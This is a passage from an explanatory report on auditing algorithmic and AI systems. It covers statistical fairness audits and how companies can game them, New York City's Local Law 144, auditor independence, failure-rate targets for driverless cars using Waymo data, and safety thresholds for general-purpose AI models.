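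If the bank switches to another model of the same type that gives the same answers to the audit's queries, its gap will still be within the permitted error of the estimate. Random sampling does not guarantee this. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor samples half of a group, and the company can then move the gap by up to 50 percentage points by changing its decisions about the other half.

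All of this depends on knowing the type of model and the make-up of the population. A model that applies a single income cut-off can produce only a few patterns of decisions. A large neural network can produce almost any pattern, so a few hundred answers rule out very little, and the advantage over random sampling may disappear.

### Stopping early

An auditor can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first positive result raises the false alarm rate, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests, a nominal rate of 5% becomes about 19%.

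The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with a running likelihood ratio. In the simplest version, the auditor compares one unacceptable gap with one acceptable gap. After each answer, the auditor divides the probability of all the answers so far under the unacceptable gap by their probability under the acceptable one. If the acceptable gap is the true one, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however many queries the auditor sends, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the ratio after every answer and stop when it reaches 20 without exceeding a 5% false alarm rate.

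*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) adapts the method to a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The test finds the best-fitting gap above the tolerance and the best-fitting gap within it, then divides the likelihood of the answers under the first by their likelihood under the second. It reports a violation if this ratio reaches 16 and compliance if it falls to about 0.21. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test data run out, the result is inconclusive. Wald's guarantee does not hold when the gaps are chosen after seeing the answers, and the researchers describe their limits as working thresholds, not exact error guarantees.

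The test compared men and women in two US census datasets, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table shows results for one model per dataset, averaged over 20 runs. "Raw outputs" are the numbers the model produces before it converts them to a probability.

| Data and metric | True gap (points) | Queries, decisions only | Queries, raw outputs | Correct verdicts, decisions only |
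|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 77 | 100% |
| California, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 708 | 75% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 3,329 | 70% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% |

Early stopping saved the most when the gap was far above the tolerance. Near the tolerance, the audit often used thousands of queries without reaching a verdict. Outright mistakes were rare. For one other model, the test falsely detected a violation in 2 of 20 runs, which is twice the nominal rate, though 20 runs are too few to estimate the error rate well.

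Pitsiorlas and colleagues also report that, in the hardest case, a fixed sample gave the right verdict every time, while the sequential test was right 20% of the time. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the fixed sample contained all 3,362 people in the relevant test data, and the researchers had calculated the "true" gap from the same people.

Access to raw outputs cut the number of queries by about two-thirds for demographic parity on the California data, but did not help with equal opportunity. A test on raw outputs also compares the groups' average outputs instead of their approval rates, which can differ even when the averages match if one group's scores are more spread out. An auditor could use raw outputs to find suspicious models quickly, but should test the decisions before accusing anyone.

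### When the auditor sees a different model

A company can answer an auditor's queries with a different model from the one its customers use. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out that auditors generally have to notify the company in advance, which gives it time to prepare. Demographic parity is especially easy to fake because it ignores whether decisions are correct, so the company only has to approve more people from one group.

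Their remedy is for the auditor to collect cases with known outcomes from independent sources. In the lending example, the bank could hide its gap by falsely claiming to approve another 120 people in group B. If it picked them at random from those it refuses, about 103 would be people who default, and its accuracy for the group would drop from 80% to about 71%. An auditor who knows that lenders usually achieve 80% would notice the drop, but one who accepts anything above 75% would let the bank add about 70 false approvals, shrinking the apparent gap from 12 percentage points to 5. A bank that chose its false approvals more carefully could hide more.

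The auditor must also keep these cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company knowing the auditor's expectations can find answers that look both fair and honest whenever such answers exist. A public benchmark is therefore a poor test of honesty. Their proofs assume that an honest company always meets the auditor's expectations, but a real one might fail to meet them because its model is unusually bad.

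Another defence is to send queries that the company can't tell apart from ordinary business. Hospitals, employers and campaign groups each have suitable cases, but usually too few for an audit, and too sensitive to share. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each organisation query the model itself and share only four numbers: how many people it asked about in each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same result as one large audit, whereas averaging the gaps in positive-decision rates found by each organisation would not, because the groups differ in size from one organisation to the next.

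Sharing counts creates a new opportunity for fraud, because nobody can check the queries behind them. In one simulation with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones were enough to make a language model with a true gap of 23 percentage points look fair. Biswas and colleagues limit how much each participant can contribute per round and give less weight to participants whose reports don't match their own earlier ones. With this defence, no clearly unfair model passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest, but models close to the tolerance remained easier to disguise. The design also assumes that dishonest participants do not coordinate, which seems optimistic if the same company is behind all of them.

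A company can use cryptography to prove that it calculated its figure correctly without revealing anyone's data. In *Verifiable Fairness*, Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023) built a system in which the company describes each person in its test data by three yes-or-no facts: whether they belong to the protected group, what actually happened and what the model predicted. These facts have eight possible combinations. For each person, the company publishes an encrypted entry and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the entry is one of the eight combinations without revealing which.

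The encryption keys are designed to cancel out when someone combines all the entries, leaving only the total for each combination. In the lending example, these totals would be the eight counts of true and false positives and negatives, which anyone could use to calculate demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds.

The proof covers the arithmetic and the form of the entries. It doesn't show that the outcomes are real, that the test data resemble the company's customers or that the predictions came from the deployed model. Toreini and colleagues assume that the company is honest about its data, on the grounds that it has an incentive to behave ethically. But if the company can be trusted to supply honest data, it could probably be trusted to do the arithmetic too. They also suggest a better safeguard, in which the auditor supplies test cases but withholds the true outcomes, so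 that the company wouldn't know which predictions would make it look fair.

### When the model changes after the audit

Many organisations build their tools on language models that another company runs. They choose a model by name, and the provider can change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of such a model remains accurate.

In the experiment, a model reads a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decides whether to invest and how much. The profiles differ only in the founder's university and name, which signals gender and origin. Facchini ran this test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total. The most consistent bias was towards founders from elite universities such as Harvard. University is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim the preference is unfair, but it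 is large enough to track over time.

Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Its average premium for an elite university had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and its preference for French names over white American ones had vanished. In a joint test, the overall pattern of nine effects had changed significantly, but no single change was significant once Facchini allowed for the study having only 36 names. The 2025 records also don't include the provider's own label for the model that answered, so the evidence of change under a fixed name is only suggestive.

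The evidence about replacements is stronger. Every model in every round favoured elite founders, but the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was about €9,000. An investor who tracked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

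Providers' published notice periods for withdrawing a model range from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could check a promise of six months' notice, the provider gave three months. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the old name kept working.

Facchini recommends new audits whenever a model changes, a version label on every response, and audits of whole classes of models. The label would be easy to add and would let an auditor match a decision to an audited version. Auditing a class could reveal a bias that all its models share, but it wouldn't give the impact ratio for one employer's tool. Organisations can avoid much of the problem by running a model on their own computers, since they decide when it changes. Others could repeat a fixed set of test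 queries every week and commission a new audit when the answers shift.

### When the model is one step among several

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a whole recruitment process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An employer sends a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into search terms. The analyst enters these into TalentClue, a commercial platform that returns a list of candidate profiles. The analyst reviews the profiles and sends a shortlist to the employer, who decides whom to hire. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

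Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.4% of women and 9.4% of men reached the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies the agency matched to women also had lower minimum salaries than those it matched to men. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Either the process excluded them or someone had removed them from the data.

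These findings show where to investigate but don't establish who is responsible. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. Neither the agency nor the auditor knew TalentClue's matching rules, and the agency kept no record of the people its searches left out. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, and legitimate differences in these might explain part of the gap in shortlisting. The reassuring figure for hiring is also limited because the agency does not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

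The date of the audit would have mattered too. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The rates themselves roughly halved over the same period. That alone would have reduced the gap to about 3 points, so something else must also have changed.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model alone would have missed these disparities. Stages and types of job do need to be examined separately, but the agency still needs an audit of the model to tell whether to retrain its analysts or replace its software.

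### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to publish an audited fairness figure for some hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

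The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates as under the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Comparing these shares can miss a serious disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

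Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though this might break discrimination law. Local Law 144 mainly requires disclosure and relies on applicants, journalists and regulators to act on what they read.

Few audit reports have been available to read. In *Null Compliance*, Wright et al. (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would and found audit reports from only 18. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies appeared in them.

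The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* explains that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's regulations, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can argue that the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

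It also biases the published figures. According to Galdón-Clavell, 96% of the audits in that study showed impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results have an incentive to stop using the tool or decide that it is exempt, so this percentage is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The city has done little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, concluded that enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller criticized the department for handling complaints poorly and reviewing companies' compliance inaccurately. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department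 had found one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would help with employers that openly ignore the law, but less with those that claim an exemption, unless the city also narrows the definition or makes employers file their reasons. Fair lending examiners don't have this difficulty, because they can go into a bank and ask which models it uses.

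### Who may audit and who pays

Under Local Law 144, an auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The rule includes no test of the auditor's competence, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation of AI models. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the law also sets conflict-of-interest rules and lets the state investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

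An earlier version of the bill shows how hard it is to define a conflict of interest. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), that version barred auditors for 12 months from taking jobs with companies they had audited, but its conflict rule exempted the audit fee. Some such exemption is unavoidable if companies pay for their own audits, but the fee is usually an auditor's largest financial interest in a client.

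The other law, SB 813, covers organisations that assess the safety risks of AI systems. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires them to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Working groups will help identify the standards. The framework is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad assessment can decline it. Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring developers of the most capable models to undergo annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition.

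The usual objection to letting companies hire their own auditors is that auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition answers with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. Its collapse shows that auditors have a lot to lose if a bad audit is exposed, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. The threat of exposure is also weaker for fairness audits, because a biased hiring tool can reject people for years without any of them finding out, whereas a company with false accounts may eventually run out of money.

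Public funding would remove the client's fee, but regulators have limited budgets, and whoever pays can still limit what the audit covers. The Barcelona audit identified possible privacy and governance risks but did not measure them, because its funding covered only bias and fairness. A reasonable compromise is for companies to pay a fee to the regulator, which then chooses the auditor and decides what the audit covers. Meta's settlement was a partial version of this arrangement, since the Justice Department had to consent to the choice of Guidehouse and a court could settle disputes over access. A state registry of auditors would give the regulator a list to choose from. Auditors would also risk losing their registration as well as a client, provided that the state investigates complaints more actively than New York City has.

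## Safety duties expressed as failure rates

An auditor can check many safety duties by counting failures, such as crashes or missed tumours, and dividing by how much people use the system. The duty becomes testable once someone sets a maximum acceptable failure rate. But the worst failures are rare, so a system can run for years without producing enough of them to measure their rate.

### Tolerable rates in older safety engineering

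A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and exposure is how often people are in situations where the hazard could hurt them. The tolerable failure rate is the highest rate at which a function may fail, given the severity and exposure.

Suppose a regulator will accept one death per 100 million miles from cars failing to notice pedestrians. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 miles, and one in ten of these failures kills someone, the car may fail to notice at most one in 10,000 pedestrians in its path.

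Aviation engineers reached their best-known target in a similar way. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The engineers therefore set a limit of one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 possible failures could destroy an airliner, so they allowed each one to happen no more than once per billion hours.

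The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels. At the highest level, a function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. An engineer can calculate such a rate from the known failure rates of parts. If each of two independent sensors fails on one demand in 10,000, both fail on one demand in 100 million.

These calculations work for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A software mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so the standard mostly prescribes how to develop and test software. Machine learning has this problem too, and a second model is a poor backup if it learned from the same data and misses the same pedestrians. Evidence about a learned system's failure rate therefore has to come largely from running the system and counting its failures.

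### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, an analyst sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show in the same way that a system meets the highest safety level in IEC 61508, an auditor would need 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single device.

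The rule assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for driverless cars. The cars in a fleet may all run the same software and so share its faults, and the company keeps changing that software as the cars accumulate miles.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

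A single death makes the task considerably longer. The table extends the calculation to records with a few deaths.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate after n miles | Miles needed to show a rate of 1.09 or less |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have only a 55% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test, which requires driving that distance without a death.

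Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, has now driven almost exactly this far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020). It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (3 instead of about 58).

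NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, and Boing Boing (2025) reported a fatal crash involving a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Waymo's total of three serious crashes includes fatal ones, so its data can contain at most one more serious crash, unless the company could not obtain a police report. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo analyzed, when another car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

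RAND's figure of 1.09 is also a poor match for this record because it counts deaths on all US roads, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), offers a closer comparison. It covers human drivers in four areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. Away from freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles.

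At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. This rough comparison favours Waymo but falls short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

Safety can be measured much sooner from injury crashes than from deaths because precision depends on the number of events, not miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than the human rate, about a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. With 180 injury crashes, chance could move Waymo's measured rate by only about 15% in either direction, much less than the gap of 82%.

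Deaths may not have fallen by the same 82%, because the reduction varies a lot between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. If the crashes that remain are more or less deadly than the ones avoided, deaths and injuries will fall by different amounts.

### Choosing the human baseline

Analysts choose which human drivers count as "comparable", and that choice affects the result. Waymo starts from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets in the areas where it operates. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate on the grounds that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

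Teoh and colleagues filtered the driverless crash data to match the reporting standard for human crashes. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology and counted only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their human baseline covers whole urban areas and is not weighted toward the streets Waymo uses.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
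|---|---:|---:|
| Waymo, all areas | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all areas | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction, all areas | 82% | 81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The overall reductions are almost the same in both analyses, although the human baseline in San Francisco is five times higher in one than in the other. Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that the reduction is real, but both rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, which no national rule requires companies to report.

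Small samples also produce odd results for individual cities. Counting crashes of every severity, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer overall but 3% more in Austin, a figure based on two crashes there.

About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison were empty, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how safely they drive. But Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty vehicles can't explain most of the difference.

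The counts ignore who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. Leaving out crashes caused by others would lower Waymo's rate, but an auditor would then need to judge fault in the human drivers' crashes too. The rate would also miss collisions that a better driver could have avoided.

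Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating human drivers does not make a car safe, because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drivers who had been drinking covered 2% of all miles, an invented figure, the death rate for the remaining drivers would be about 40% lower than the overall rate. A fleet would then need about 460 million miles without a death to match sober drivers, instead of 275 million.

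### The November 2026 freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Despite that headline, the order covers only California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere too, affecting five operating areas in all.

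The department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The 82% figure could not have revealed this fault. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to compare. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives past a road crew without hitting anyone.

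Including freeways would have helped less than one might expect. Suppose construction closures made up 0.1% of a fleet's miles, and the crash rate there was 100 times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate would rise by only about 10%, so an 82% reduction would become 80%. Hardly anyone reading that average would suspect a problem, even though the road workers would be in serious danger.

A better metric for this hazard is the share of closures that the cars wrongly enter. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without wrongly entering any to show that the share is below one in 1,000. Waymo could collect some of that evidence on test tracks or in simulation, if the imitation closures resemble real ones. Each substantial software change would weaken the evidence collected before it.

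California was right to act without waiting for a statistically significant number of injuries to workers. Three cars in one closure are strong evidence of a shared fault, especially after an attempted repair, even though they are of little use for estimating the average rate. A regulator therefore needs both an average and a way to act on individual hazards. Waymo makes a similar distinction. It says its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

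### How laws state the target

The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems comes closest to giving a number. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below RAND's figure for American drivers. At 50 miles per hour it is 0.2, because a fixed hourly rate allows fewer deaths per mile at higher speeds.

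The figure is not a legal limit, and a manufacturer can use another metric or method if it shows that the result leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. A manufacturer also couldn't prove that it meets the figure by driving before launch, because that would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The regulation relies on simulation, track and road tests, checks of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports from vehicles in use.

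Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses a comparison, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is more demanding than the human average but harder to turn into a rate, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo has the same difficulty with its model of an alert, sober driver. It can use the model to judge responses to a particular conflict, but not to produce a comparable crash rate.

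The British test works better for single events. An assessor does not need a million miles of data to judge whether a careful driver would have entered the closure on Route 101. Assessors might disagree about harder cases, such as how much to slow down beside a parked van, so the government would still need to describe what careful driving means in those situations.

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider must state the system's accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The article does not apply directly to driverless cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle rules, but it will apply to many AI medical devices.

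An auditor could check whether the declared accuracy of software that looks for tumours in scans is correct, but could not tell from the law alone whether it is high enough. The choice of metric matters as much as the score. If one patient in 100 has a tumour, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses every tumour. The provider should report the share of tumours missed and the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. To measure robustness, it should also report how both rates change when the scans come from another hospital's scanner.

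### The draft risk-management standard

Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers to manage risk. They must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The draft European standard for risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Like ISO 14971, the established risk-management standard for medical devices, it does not specify an acceptable level.

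One maker of the tumour software could therefore accept missing one tumour in 20, and another one in 100. An auditor could fail either company for exceeding its own limit, but could not determine from the standard alone which limit to use. As with the bias standard, following the finished version would create a presumption of compliance once the EU cites it. Authorities could still dispute a provider's judgement, but they would have no official number to support their case.

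A single number would fit this standard as poorly as a single formula would fit the bias standard, because a missed tumour and a faulty machine guard differ in severity, exposure and the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. A number can also become outdated as technology improves, so that products worse than they need to be still meet it. Setting it too strictly can also cause harm by delaying safer products. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

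However, a provider that sets its own limit gains from making it lenient, while patients and pedestrians bear most of the harm. A company with a strict limit may also lose sales to one with a lax limit, and buyers can't easily compare products whose makers define acceptable risk differently. The variety of products justifies having many limits, but that doesn't mean each company should set its own.

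The EU's driving regulation offers a workable compromise. Regulators could publish an indicative limit for each serious and countable harm in a particular use, and let a provider depart from it if it publishes its reasons. For software that detects tumours, they could start from the share of tumours that radiologists miss on the same kind of scan. The provider would keep some freedom to design its tests, but it would have to explain why its patients should accept a risk above the limit.

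## Safety thresholds for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model writes code, answers medical questions and plans holidays, so its maker can't name a single failure to count, as the maker of tumour-detection software can. The harms that most worry governments, such as a man-made epidemic, are also too rare to count. Laws and companies therefore set thresholds on five other quantities.

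| Threshold on | Quantity | Who can check it | Distance from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Anyone with the training records; others can only estimate it | Very far, because a large model may be harmless |
| Capability | Score on tests of dangerous skills | Anyone who has the test and can run the model | Far, because someone must also misuse the skill and get past the safeguards |
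| Harmful outputs | Share of dangerous requests that the model fulfils | Anyone who can query the model | Closer, though an answer may be wrong or already public |
| Strength of safeguards | Share of attacks stopped, or the effort needed to get through | Testers with permission to attack the system | Close, if the testers try as hard as real attackers |
| Probability of harm | Expected frequency of a given disaster | Nobody directly; reviewers can examine the assumptions | None, if the estimate is right |

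The quantities closest to the harm are mostly the hardest to check.

### Training compute

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations.

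Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model in the example falls just short of this threshold, but one with twice as many parameters would exceed it. The larger model's provider would have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but the model could still be lawful to sell. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

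California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, which is an advantage over any test score. But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date because, as the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If, hypothetically, the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027.

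California's limit of 10^26 operations may already have this problem. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took less than that to train, and often far less, including some that advanced the state of the art. The law's count could be higher because it includes later modifications, and a developer is covered if it has trained even one model above the limit. Still, the limit is a poor way to find dangerous models if some of the most capable ones fall below it.

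Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which policy organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

### Tests of dangerous capability

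Many developers specify in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, researchers can have novices simulate the key steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

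Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 35 of 100 succeed with it. The model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 27. Someone must still decide whether 15 points is too much. The simulation also omits some steps of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

Such trials are slow, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can grade. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

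Developers often argue that a model is safe by showing that it can't do certain things. A benchmark can't support that argument once every new model scores near the maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research skills are getting harder to measure.

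Even a new benchmark may measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about half were designed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that were not clearly defined. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models.

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' safety scores with a general capability score based on many ordinary tests. The two rose together on several safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. On tests of dangerous skills, more capable models usually look less safe. For both kinds of test, comparing a model with others of similar general capability is more informative.

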